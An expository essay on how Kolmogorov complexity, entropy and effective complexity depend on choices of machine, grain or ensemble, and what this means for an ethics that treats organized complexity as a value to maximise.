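# How measures of complexity and entropy depend on the observer's choices, and whether complexity can still be a goal to maximise

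## Complexity as a goal, and the choices behind any measure of it

Most theories of value locate the good in the lives of people, or more widely of creatures that can feel. A smaller family of theories holds that complexity, order or organisation is good in itself, whatever has it, so a world that gains structure becomes better to that extent. An early example is the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's 1912 book on an "energetic imperative". It belongs to thermoethics, a tradition which holds that agents should make the most of usable energy and avoid needless waste and disorder. The philosopher Luciano Floridi later built an ethics on information. Vidal and Heylighen list several such proposals in a paper on ethics and complexity, and want a Copernican revolution that would extend ethics beyond human beings to all moral agents.

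A theory that makes complexity a goal needs a maximand, the quantity that agents ought to make as large as possible. Computer science and physics offer several candidates, but each contains a free parameter, a choice that the definition leaves open and that someone must make before the measure yields a number. This matters a good deal once the number is supposed to guide action.

### An ethics of organized complexity

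In their 2019 book chapter *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye argue that organized complexity, as distinct from randomness, has intrinsic value. They measure it by logical depth, which the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to rebuild an object from a nearly shortest description of it. A short program can produce a row of a million zeros almost at once. No short program can produce a record of a million coin tosses, so the best program simply copies the record out, which is also quick. A short program can produce the first million digits of π, but it must run for a long time. The digits of π are therefore deep, while the zeros and the coin tosses are shallow. Vidal and Delahaye hold that depth makes living beings, books and scientific theories worth keeping.

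They draw three imperatives from this. The first is to preserve existing organized complexity, because it took time and effort to arise; their examples range from UNESCO's heritage sites to hard disk backups. The second is to augment it. This takes patience, because by Bennett's "slow growth law" deep objects do not arise quickly from shallow ones. It also requires deciding how to account for distribution (total, sum over parts, or level of the poorest part), which they leave open. The third is to promote, recursively, whatever preserves and augments organized complexity. For example, a composer writes a piece and records it so that it will not vanish, someone else funds a library to hold the recording, and a citizen helps a government that raises taxes for libraries. The library's security system has little depth itself, but it is valuable because it protects the books.

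Much of ordinary morality is supposed to follow from the goal of maximising complexity. Killing a person destroys a structure of great depth. Burning one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than burning the last copy, and members of a rare species have extra weight for the same reason.

Vidal and Delahaye, however, want an ethics that goes well beyond ordinary morality. It should hold for "any valuating agent", including humans, organisations, robots, software agents and extraterrestrials, and it should assign value to any physical object and even to the contents of simulated or purely mathematical worlds. They contrast it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is universal only among humans and would probably make no sense to a being in another galaxy. They also think a purely human-centred ethics could not judge whether it would be bad to annihilate a newly found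 planet full of life.

The mathematics is meant to secure all this. Earlier information ethics relied on semantic information, data that are meaningful and true, and so faced the question of who the data are meaningful to. Logical depth concerns only the arrangement of symbols, so Vidal and Delahaye call their basic notion "purely syntactic and mathematical, without the need to refer to cognitive agents". This is a stronger claim than universal scope, because a human-centred ethics could also cover every object in the universe, if only by considering what each is worth to us, and would still have agents in its foundations.

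Vidal and Delahaye concede in passing that other ethics could start from other conceptions of complexity and would reach "somewhat different results". The size of that difference matters, because there are many conceptions to choose from. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2020) reviews a long list of measures and concludes that each captures some feature of complex systems and none captures complexity as such. Vidal and Delahaye would probably answer that anything one tries to maximise, including happiness, is difficult to apply. That is a fair reply about distribution, but it does not obviously cover a gap in the measure itself, since nobody can add up or share out depth without first having a figure for the depth of each thing.

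### Strings, programs and the choice of machine

The measures from computer science apply to bit strings, finite rows of 0s and 1s. A program is a list of instructions, which can also be written as a bit string. In the 1930s, Alan Turing defined a very simple machine that follows such instructions. As Searle describes it in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a Turing machine has a tape of 0s and 1s and can do four things: change a 0 to a 1, change a 1 to a 0, move one square left, or move one square right. Each instruction gives a condition and the action to take when the condition holds. Turing also proved that some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program, given a suitable description of it. This is why the same laptop can be used to type a letter and play chess.

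The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine output x. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a low K, because "print 01 half a million times" is short. A typical record of coin tosses has a K close to its own length.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which depends on the universal machine that runs the program. There are infinitely many universal machines, so someone has to choose one as the reference. An engineer could build a universal machine that prints the whole of *Hamlet* from a one-bit program, and on that machine *Hamlet* would be among the simplest texts. Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, a companion paper to their ethics, give the standard answer, the invariance theorem, by which K "does not really depend"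 on the programming language as long as the language is universal. For any two given machines, the theorem limits the difference in K to a fixed number of bits, the additive constant, whatever the string, but that constant can be arbitrarily large for some pairs of machines. Logical depth also depends on the choice of machine, and on a cutoff for how close to the shortest a program must be.

An earlier choice, easy to miss in ethics, is how to encode the object as a bit string. Vidal and Delahaye say that finite numerical objects can be turned into strings without loss of generality. This is true of numbers, but a painting must first be scanned at some resolution, and for a rainforest someone must decide whether to record the trees, the cells or the atoms. Searle objects far more radically that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" and that nothing is a 0 or a 1 until someone treats it as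 one. With enough ingenuity, he argues, one could find a pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him that matches the structure of the word processor WordStar. If he is right, a purely syntactic measure of physical things already refers to the agent who assigns the symbols.

Searle's claim is contested. He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably stop every wall from running every program, although he thinks computation would still depend on an observer. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), a reply in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, critically examines his arguments. But even if walls do not run every program, a complexity ethics still faces a difficulty, because the same forest gives different strings at different resolutions. Delahaye and Vidal partly acknowledge this when they call the transfer of computational concepts into physics a delicate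 step and list "the granularity of computation" among its open issues.

### Microstates, macrostates and the choice of grain

Physics meets the question of resolution in its own measure of disorder. The microstate of a system is its exact state in full detail, for a gas the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a class of microstates that one treats as the same, for instance all those with a given volume, energy and pressure. A rule that sorts microstates into macrostates is a coarse-graining, and the level of detail it keeps is its grain. The entropy of a system is then the logarithm of the number W of microstates in its macrostate,

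S = log W,

where a logarithm to base 2 gives the answer in bits. (Physicists multiply by a constant to get their usual units.) High entropy means that very many detailed arrangements look alike at the chosen grain.

*Relative information at the foundation of physics* (Rovelli, 2013) gives an example of how entropy depends on the observer's coarse-graining. A box holds balls that are white or black and, independently, charged or neutral. Suppose there are four balls, one of each combination, and a microstate specifies which half of the box each ball is in, giving 2⁴ = 16 microstates. In the actual arrangement, both white balls are on the left and both black ones on the right. An observer who counts the balls of each colour on each side finds only one compatible microstate, so the entropy is log 1 = 0. A colour-blind observer with an electrometer finds one charged and one neutral ball on each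 side. Either charged ball and either neutral ball could be on the left, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 compatible microstates and the entropy is 2 bits. If the charged balls are instead on the left and the neutral ones on the right, the entropy is 2 bits for the first observer and 0 for the second.

The gap between the two observers' entropies grows with the size of the system. With a hundred balls, twenty-five of each combination, a box perfectly sorted by colour has an entropy of 0 bits for the first observer and about 94 bits for the second, out of 100 bits for all possible arrangements. Rovelli argues that both observers are right, because he sees entropy as a property of the relation between two interacting systems. That may well be correct in physics, but an agent instructed to keep the box as orderly as possible still does not know which way to sort the balls.

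### Ensembles and the choice of regularities

An ensemble is a set of possible states with a probability for each, to which one takes the actual state to belong. Claude Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain an ensemble leaves us,

H = −Σ p log p,

with the sum running over all the states and p the probability of each. Wiesner and Ladyman illustrate it with an election, where H captures how hard the outcome is to predict. Two candidates with equal chances give 1 bit; chances of 90 and 10 per cent give about 0.47. If an ensemble contains W states and all are equally likely, H comes out as log W, so counting microstates is a special case.

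The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used ensembles to build a measure of complexity that ignores randomness. Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003) define the effective complexity of a thing, in nontechnical terms, as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. Formally, it is the Kolmogorov complexity of the ensemble in which the thing is a typical member. For example, a million coin tosses are a typical member of the set of all strings a million bits long. Describing that set requires only the length, so the tosses have almost no effective complexity.

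But nothing so far requires us to choose that set. The string also belongs to the set that contains only that string, which takes about a million bits to describe. The string's effective complexity can therefore be anywhere from nearly zero to about a million bits, depending on how many of its features one treats as regular and how many as accidental. Wiesner and Ladyman report that Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves call the measure subjective for this reason, and add that an instruction to find the ensemble of a rainforest is too vague to carry out. There is a separate literature on whether a further rule could pick the right ensemble.

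### Three senses of "observer-relative"

A quantity is observer-relative if it depends on a choice of machine, grain or ensemble. The term often does not imply subjectivity, because people use it for quite different kinds of dependence.

Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but it is not a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward through a train at 5 km/h may be moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither figure is the true one, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, treats entropy as relative in the same sense and compares it to the daily rotation of the sky, which is real but due to our own motion. He points out that his knowledge of the molecules in a cup of tea is not what makes the tea cool. The relevant variables are those through which a system interacts with something else. The same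 box of air therefore has one entropy function when it pushes a single piston and another when it pushes two, one with a filter that lets oxygen through and the other with a filter that lets nitrogen through.

A forecaster's probability depends on what the forecaster knows. One forecaster may give a candidate a 90 per cent chance and another 50, and both may have reasoned correctly if only one of them has seen the latest poll. Evidence constrains these probabilities, so they are not arbitrary, but they can change while everything about the election stays the same. This would be an awkward property in a quantity to maximise, because an agent could change its score by reading the news or avoiding it.

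Whether a plant is a weed depends on people's interests. A poppy in a wheat field is a weed to the farmer but may be exactly what a painter wants there, and examining its cells would not settle whether it is a weed. Searle's use of "observer-relative" is close to this. An object's mass is intrinsic to it, whereas it is a screwdriver only because people use it, made it or regard it as one. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, stresses in his account of Searle that it is still an objectively ascertainable fact that the thing is a screwdriver. That fact depends on there being people who have a use for screwdrivers.

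These differences matter for an ethics of complexity, as the example of velocity shows. Suppose two cars drive along a straight road at 50 km/h, one east and one west. For a cyclist riding east at 20 km/h, the westbound car is faster, at 70 km/h against 30. For a cyclist riding west at the same speed, the eastbound car is faster. All these speeds are objective, but the instruction to favour the faster car is underdetermined, meaning that it does not settle which outcome is better until someone chooses a frame of reference. Other changes of convention preserve the ranking. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, changes every reading but not the order of hot and cold. For each measure of complexity, we therefore need to ask whether a change of machine, grain or ensemble reverses the ranking of outcomes or only relabels them, and whether any reversal affects outcomes that agents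 actually have to choose between.

If changing a measure's parameter reverses which of two things counts as more complex, someone must fix the parameter and needs a reason for the choice. Mathematics or physics might supply one. If neither does, the obvious remaining source is what people happen to notice, use and care about. Complexity then begins to look less like a train's speed, which is measured relative to the ground, and more like the category "weed", which depends on human interests. Vidal and Delahaye offered their ethics to robots and extraterrestrials because its foundation makes no mention of humans, but the choice of parameter may bring human values back in.

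## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of universal machine

Shannon's entropy applies to ensembles, and many objects do not come with one. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov (1968) asked what real meaning there is in asking how much information *War and Peace* contains. Shannon's formula would require placing the novel in a set of "possible novels" and giving each a probability. He found the question no clearer for the hereditary information of a cockroach. His alternative was the complexity K, which Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached independently at about the same time. K requires no ensemble, but it does require choosing a machine.

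### Complexity relative to a machine

Write U(p) for the output of a machine U on the program p, and |p| for the length of p in bits. The complexity of a string x on U is then

K_U(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

and it is infinite if no program makes U output x. As Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, observes, this yields a separate complexity measure for every machine. Some of them are useless. On a machine that ignores its program and always outputs a single 0, every string but one has infinite complexity.

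Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, fix their reference machine "once and for all" and only then drop the subscript.

The definition also has a plain version and a prefix version. In the plain version, the machine can detect where its program ends, as if a blank followed the last bit. In the prefix version, the program's own bits must mark where it ends, which takes some extra bits but lets programmers join programs end to end without separators. For a string of n bits, the two complexities differ by at most a fixed multiple of log n. The arguments about the choice of machine apply to both.

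### The invariance theorem

In symbols, the invariance theorem is that for two universal machines U and V (of a kind specified below) there is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is short. Since U is universal, there is a program s that makes U imitate V: U runs s, which then treats whatever bits come after it as a program for V. Such a program is an interpreter for V. Now take any string x, and let q be a shortest program for x on V, so that |q| = K_V(x). Give U the string sq, that is, s followed immediately by q. U does with q what V would have done and outputs x. So there is a program for x on U with length |s| + K_V(x), and the shortest one cannot be longer than that:

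K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |s|.

For the other direction, let t be an interpreter for U that runs on V. The same steps give K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |t|, so c can be the larger of |s| and |t|. The constant is then the length of an interpreter, which depends on U and V but not on x.

Bédard makes the constant explicit by numbering all Turing machines. To imitate a machine V, his machine U takes an input that starts with as many 1s as V's number has bits, followed by a 0, V's number and a program for V. The 1s and the 0 show where the number ends. If V's number is 50 bits long, a program for V needs 50 + 1 + 50 = 101 extra bits to run on U.

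The proof, however, requires more than universality. U must also accept V's program unchanged, right after the interpreter, and Bédard describes a universal machine W that does not. W can run any program for any machine, but only if the program is written in unary, as a row of 1s whose length is the program's place in the list of all strings. The machine's number must also be in unary, with a single 0 between the two rows. Only about m²/2 of the inputs shorter than m bits have this form, so at least half of all 100-bit strings need a program of 2⁵⁰ bits or more on W, against little more than 100 bits on an ordinary machine. The gap grows without limit for longer strings. The theorem therefore holds only between machines that are "additively optimal", meaning that their shortest programs are at most a fixed number of bits longer than those of any other given machine. Delahaye and Vidal's claim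 that K does not really depend on the language as long as it is universal needs this stronger condition. Only machines that meet it are serious candidates for a reference machine.

### A machine built for one string

An additively optimal machine can still have very short programs for arbitrarily chosen strings, like the machine that prints *Hamlet* from a single bit. Let x be the record of a million coin tosses and y a string of a million zeros. On an ordinary machine U, K_U(x) is almost certainly close to a million. The program for y needs only a print instruction of fixed length and the number of zeros, n. Grünwald and Vitányi count log n bits for the number itself and 2 log log n bits to mark where it ends, which comes to about 29 bits when n is a million.

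Now suppose an engineer builds V from U by two rules:

V(0) = x

V(1p) = U(p), for every program p.

V is additively optimal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit, a 1 that serves as the interpreter for U. For every string z other than x, K_V(z) = K_U(z) + 1. But K_V(x) = 1, so on V the coin-toss string x is simpler than the string of zeros.

The invariance theorem still holds for U and V, but the constant c has to be about a million bits. An interpreter for V that runs on U must output x when the program is 0, so it has to contain x or a program for x. The smallest c that works for this pair is K_U(x) − 1, because K_U and K_V differ by that much on x and by one bit on every other string.

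The engineer can favour more than one string. Suppose the machine reads the first 20 bits of its program as a block, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible blocks. One block can tell the machine to run the rest of the program on U, and each of the others can print a text of the engineer's choice. More than a million chosen texts then have a complexity of 20 bits each, while the complexity of every other string is only 20 bits higher than on U.

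The invariance theorem states that for every pair of universal machines there is a constant c such that, for every string, the two complexities differ by at most c. The constant depends on the pair, and no single c works for all pairs. Suppose someone proposes c = 1,000. We can take a typical string of 2,000 random bits and build a universal machine tailored to produce it from a very short program. The string's complexity on that machine will then be about 2,000 bits lower than on a standard machine. The same construction, with a long enough string, rules out any other proposed c.

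The theorem also doesn't determine the complexity of a single string taken alone. An engineer can reduce it to one bit, as with x, or make it as high as desired with a machine that runs programs only if a long row of padding comes first. Grünwald and Vitányi's view that complexity is "an objective attribute of the described object alone" is therefore hard to accept without qualification. They do add that this holds up to an additive constant, but for any particular finite string the constant may account for all of its complexity.

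Their claim is better suited to infinite sequences. For the first n binary digits of π, K grows no faster than log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, while for n coin tosses it grows, with overwhelming probability, about as fast as n. As n increases, K/n therefore goes to 0 for π and to 1 for the tosses. Switching between additively optimal machines changes K by at most a constant c, and c/n goes to 0, so these limits are properties of the sequences and not of the machine.

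### When two strings keep their order

To decide which of two strings is the more complex, one needs only their order, and the order can be more robust than the numbers. Suppose that K_U and K_V never differ by more than c, and that a is more complex than b on U by more than 2c bits. In the worst case a loses c bits in the move from U to V while b gains c. Even then

K_V(a) ≥ K_U(a) − c > K_U(b) + c ≥ K_V(b),

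so a is still the more complex string on V. For example, let c be 500 bits, K_U(a) 5,000 and K_U(b) 3,900. On V, a has at least 4,500 bits and b at most 4,400. If K_U(b) had been 4,200, the values on V could have been 4,500 for a and 4,700 for b, and the order would have changed.

In general, one cannot improve on the figure of 2c. One can build a machine that runs U's programs only when they are preceded by c 1s, and give it one extra program, starting with 0, that outputs a and is c bits shorter than the best program for a on U. The shortest program for a is then c bits shorter than on U, and the shortest program for every other string is c bits longer. If a was more complex than another string by less than 2c bits on U, it is less complex on the new machine.

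For a particular pair of machines the threshold may be lower. The proof of the invariance theorem gives one interpreter for each direction, and two strings keep their order once the gap between their complexities exceeds the sum of the interpreters' lengths. This hardly helps with the tailored machine. One interpreter is a single bit and the other needs at least K_U(x) − 1 bits, so the sum is at least K_U(x). The complexity of x cannot exceed that of any other string by more than K_U(x), so the gap never passes this threshold.

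### How large the constants are

How much the choice of machine matters in practice depends on the size of c for machines that people might actually use. The computer scientist John Tromp designed a minimal programming language in 2004 partly to make such constants concrete. A program in it consists only of functions and their applications to one another. The code 00 introduces a function, 01 applies one term to another, and a row of 1s followed by a 0 stands for a variable. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives the language's universal machine in full, written in the language itself. It takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes, and a longer variant that handles whole bytes takes 355 bits. Both are self-interpreters, so a program with one of them placed in front still runs but is longer by that many bits.

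Tromp also gives an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands that is notoriously unpleasant to write in. A string's complexity in Tromp's byte-based language can therefore exceed its complexity in Brainfuck by at most 829 bits, give or take a byte for the marker that ends the Brainfuck program. A bound in the other direction would require an interpreter for Tromp's language written in Brainfuck, which he leaves as an exercise for enthusiasts, so he gives a figure for only one direction.

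These numbers agree rather well with a guess Kolmogorov made much earlier. He conceded that fixing a particular programming method would remove the constants, but doubted that anyone could do this "without explicit arbitrariness". But he supposed that "reasonable" methods would give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. On that assumption, the complexity of *War and Peace* is defined "with what amounts to uniqueness".

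The novel's size supports Kolmogorov's view, if c is indeed in the hundreds. In experiments at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts continued. Kolmogorov reports upper estimates, based on their success, of between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character, given what the guesser already knew of the language and style. *War and Peace* has roughly three million characters, so it would come to something like three or four million bits, of which 829 is under 0.03 per cent. The choice between two such languages matters far less here than the difficulty of estimating K, since the spread between 0.9 and 1.4 amounts to about a million and a half bits over the whole novel.

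Still, Kolmogorov's claim was a supposition, and Tromp's figures support it only for very small languages, one of which Tromp designed to be terse. An interpreter for a language with as many features as Java would presumably be much longer than 829 bits. The constant between Java and Tromp's language might then reach the tens of thousands of bits that Kolmogorov thought unreasonable, though even this would be a small fraction of *War and Peace*.

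### Short strings and typical strings

When the constant is a few hundred bits, which of two short strings is more complex may depend entirely on the machine. Kolmogorov himself thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100, and held that such estimates mean something only when the quantities are large. The shortest complete program in Tromp's language, 0010, copies its input to its output, so the plain complexity of an n-bit string is at most n + 4. Two strings of at most 100 bits can therefore differ in K by no more than 104 bits. If c is 500, the 2c rule guarantees the order of two strings only when their complexities differ by more than 1,000 bits, and no string shorter than about 1,000 bits (125 characters of ordinary text) can exceed another's complexity by that much.

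The choice of machine can affect which of two strings is more complex even when both are long. Two editions of *War and Peace* that differ by a single sentence are each millions of bits long, but their complexities may be only about a hundred bits apart, so another machine with the same c could reverse their order. Whether the order can reverse depends on the size of the difference in complexity, and greater length only makes larger differences possible.

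At the opposite extreme from the tailored x, most long strings have nearly the same complexity on every machine. This follows from counting. There is one program of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so the number of programs shorter than m bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1.

Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^m strings have a complexity below m. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the share with a complexity below n − 10 is less than 2^(n−10)/2^n, or one in 1,024. More than 99.9 per cent of strings of any given length above ten bits therefore cannot be shortened by more than ten bits.

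This argument depends only on the number of programs, not on what they do, so it applies to every machine, including V. The engineer gave x a one-bit program, but no machine can have more than two one-bit programs. A machine with a copying program of fixed length can print any string using a program as long as the string plus that fixed length, which is 4 bits in Tromp's language. On such a machine, nearly all strings of length n therefore have complexity close to n. For any two machines, at least 99.8 per cent of strings of length n have complexity above n − 10 on both.

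If nearly all strings of the same length have nearly the same complexity, then almost any two of them differ by much less than 2c, so the invariance theorem does not guarantee that their order stays the same on another universal machine. The counting argument also leaves out the objects that make complexity seem worth having, such as books, pictures and genomes, because they belong to the small minority of strings with regularities that a program can exploit.

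A further obstacle to using the 2c rule on such objects is that no program can compute K for every string. Bédard proves this with a version of the paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described" in a given number of syllables. Suppose a program could compute K. A programmer could then write another that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds some number B. This program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about 2 log B bits to state B, which for large B is fewer than B bits in total. So a program shorter than B bits would print a string whose shortest program is longer than B bits, which is a contradiction.

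Upper limits on K remain easy to find, since the length of any program that prints a string gives one. Tromp has a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones, while the compressor gzip needs 344 bits to describe the same output. But the 2c rule also requires a lower limit for the string that is supposed to be more complex, and no general method supplies one for a novel or a genome.

By the counting argument, the chance that a million fair coin tosses produce a string of complexity below 999,000 is less than one in 2^1000, on any machine chosen before the tosses. If the complexity is at least 999,000 and the constant c is in the hundreds, the tosses are more complex than the million zeros on both machines, by a margin hundreds of times larger than 2c. Only a machine like V, built after the tosses with their outcome inside it, reverses this order. Kolmogorov would surely have called V unreasonable,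 but his paper does not define "reasonable", and V satisfies every condition of the theorem.

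## Whether any universal machine is the natural one

To justify Kolmogorov's confidence in "reasonable" programming methods, we need a test that rules out the machine V, which prints x, a string of a million coin tosses, from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, regard such machines as a "philosophical nuisance". An engineer would have to know x beforehand to build V, which Rathmanner and Hutter compare to wiring a long arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. They assume that the reference machine is natural, meaning that it has no extreme bias of this kind, and then look for a formal criterion to replace the intuition.

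### Short interpreters

Two universal machines that read descriptions of other machines in the same way give the same output on every input, so K is the same on both, even if they are built differently. Choosing a reference machine therefore means choosing an encoding, a scheme that assigns each machine a description in bits. V differs from the ordinary machine U only in its encoding, which reserves the shortest code for printing x. Rathmanner and Hutter think it may be easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine, but they concede that the core problem remains.

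One candidate is assembly, the low-level code that a processor runs. A programmer might invent a language in which "print j" produces a long, complex string, but the compiled program would still have to contain that string. Compiling to assembly therefore exposes a rigged language, but not a rigged processor. To detect a rigged processor, Rathmanner and Hutter turn to what Hutter had earlier called the short compiler assumption, which counts a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. With U as the reference, V fails, because any interpreter for V on U has to contain x.

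The criterion needs a threshold for "short" and an agreed reference machine. There is no agreed machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that settling the matter by picking the most natural one would be circular.

Requiring only that natural machines have short interpreters for one another would remove the need for a reference machine, but it would not determine which machines are natural. Suppose two programming languages both include x in their standard libraries. An interpreter for one, written in the other, can call x from the library, so it can be short. Each language is then natural by the standard of the other, but Java is not, since an interpreter for either of them written in Java would have to spell x out. The requirement therefore only sorts languages into groups. Counting members doesn't show which group is the natural one, because every group is infinite.

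Rathmanner and Hutter fall back on the claim that the exact choice hardly matters as long as the machine is intuitively natural, since K will then be roughly the same on all such machines. That is probably good enough for most of algorithmic information theory. But we would still have to use intuition to decide which machines qualify, and the criterion was meant to replace intuition.

### Ranking strings by how often small machines print them

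Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, approached the question by experiment. They used algorithmic probability, the chance that a machine given random bits as input outputs a particular string. A given program of l bits occurs with probability 2^(−l), so strings with short programs appear often. Up to an additive constant, K is minus the logarithm of a string's algorithmic probability. One can therefore run many machines, count their outputs and treat the frequent strings as the simple ones. If different kinds of machine gave the same ranking, that ranking would have some claim to be natural.

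They compared two kinds of machine. The first was the 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols, which they started once on a tape of 0s and once on a tape of 1s. The second was the 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates at every step based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started the automata from a single 1 among 0s and from a single 0 among 1s. For strings of length n, each machine ran for 10n steps, and the sample of machines grew with n until it included nearly all of them at n = 12.

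Among the Turing machines' three-bit outputs, 000 and 111 each had a frequency of about 0.44, while 001 and 110 each had 0.003. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of these frequencies gives a complexity of about 1.2 bits for 000 and 8.4 bits for 001. This method therefore gives values for strings so short that the constant in the invariance theorem would normally exceed any difference in their complexity.

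Delahaye and Zenil then grouped each string with its reversal and with the string that has 0s and 1s exchanged, assuming that these have equal complexity, and compared the two rankings. They measured agreement with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives their coefficients for some lengths, with the number of groups that exist at each length.

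| String length | Groups that exist | Groups compared | Spearman coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 72 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 272 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1,056 | 11 | 0.80 |

The agreement is real but covers very little. At length 12, the comparison includes about one group in a hundred, presumably because such small machines never print the rest. The strings they do print are probably the very regular ones, which most people would have called simple anyway.

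Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that each ranking converges as the machines grow, and that both converge to the same limit. They define a natural model of computation as one that preserves the limiting order to within a small tolerance. If the conjectures are true, this would be a precise criterion, and a tailored machine would fail it. But they also announce experiments on other models of computation, including some that "clearly are not" order-preserving, so someone must decide beforehand which kinds of machine define the limit. The method also involves smaller choices, such as giving every table of rules equal weight and reading the output from the cells that the machine's head has visited. Rathmanner and Hutter would call these choices of encoding.

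### Machines that imitate one another at random

V needs a single bit to imitate U, while U needs about a million bits to imitate V. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, based a test of naturalness on this asymmetry. Unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, so a machine that others often imitate by chance is probably natural.

Müller's procedure feeds random bits to a universal machine, one at a time. Each bit often changes which machine the original machine behaves like from then on. Once V has read a 1, it behaves exactly like U. If it reads a 0 instead, it can only print x and is no longer universal. The procedure skips any bit that would make the machine non-universal, and picks between 0 and 1 with equal probability when both would keep it universal. The result is a random walk between machines that moves from V to U in one step, but could return only by drawing roughly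 a million particular bits.

If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, whatever its starting point, those shares would be called a stationary distribution. Averaging a string's algorithmic probability over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a K that depends on no particular machine.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle. He constructs an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mₙ reads a block of n bits. If the bits are all 0, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of staying in the series is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃, and the product of all these chances is about 0.289. A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least about a 29 per cent chance of never returning to M₁. Since every universal machine can lead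 to every other, the chance of finding the walk at any given machine falls to zero over time, so the machines have no long-run shares that add up to 1. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. Müller gives the example of a set in which a particular string u always resets the machine to a fixed universal machine. The resulting probabilities still depend on which string and which fixed machine one picks.

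He also makes a more general argument, based on renaming strings. Let y be a string of a million 0s, and let σ be the rule that swaps x and y and leaves every other string alone. Applying σ to the output of U gives a new machine that prints y whenever U would print x, and x whenever U would print y. On this renamed machine, the coin tosses have a complexity of a few dozen bits and the zeros a complexity of about a million. Unlike V, the renamed machine is exactly as hard for U to imitate as U is for it. More generally, applying σ to every machine in a set doesn't change how easily any of them imitates the others, so a criterion based only on imitation cannot distinguish the original set from the renamed one.

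Müller gives this a physical meaning. To speak of the complexity of a gas in a box, one must first write its microstate as a string, which requires choosing a data format and whether the positions or the velocities come first. Any two computable encodings differ by a computable renaming. He concludes that, because of this ambiguity, every attempt to remove the additive constants must fail.

The theorem about random imitation is proven, but the wider conclusion is only argued for. One could object that σ ignores the internal structure of strings, since a string of zeros repeats itself and the coin tosses do not. Delahaye and Zenil treat only reversal and the exchange of 0s and 1s as harmless, and a criterion that respected this structure might rule out σ. That could perhaps make one K natural for strings as mathematical objects, but it would help little with a gas or a forest, because someone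 must first choose how to encode it as a string.

Another idea is to average over all universal machines, giving each some weight, without looking for the ideal weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, applies this to Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives each program p the weight 2^(−|p|) and predicts by combining the programs that fit the data so far. Young proves that averaging these predictors over all universal machines, with any positive weights that a program can approximate from below, gives the predictor of some single universal machine. Conversely, every single-machine predictor is an average of this kind. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with an equivalent choice of weights.

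### Machines that carry knowledge

If mathematics does not pick out a machine, one might choose a machine to suit its users. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, designed a small language to describe patterns as people find them, using operations such as printing and repeating. It can describe every binary string, but they kept it too weak to be universal because a universal machine can find regularities that people do not. For example, the first forty binary digits of π after the point look random to people, but a universal machine finds a regularity in them. The restriction also makes complexity in the language computable in a reasonable time.

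Romano and colleagues fitted the language to strings that people had produced while trying to be random. The fitted measure passed three tests. Human strings were less complex than those from a pseudorandom generator. They also became simpler over time, which the researchers put down to fatigue. A fit to the earlier part of one person's output predicted the later part better than an average fit did. Romano and colleagues report that a simple measure of this sort, in earlier work by Falk and Konold, also agreed well with people's judgements of what looks random.

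This removes the arbitrariness, but only by taking human minds as the standard, and they hypothesise that each person has their own machine. The invariance theorem does not cover such a language either. For long stretches of π, the complexity measured in this language would presumably grow far beyond the complexity measured on any universal machine.

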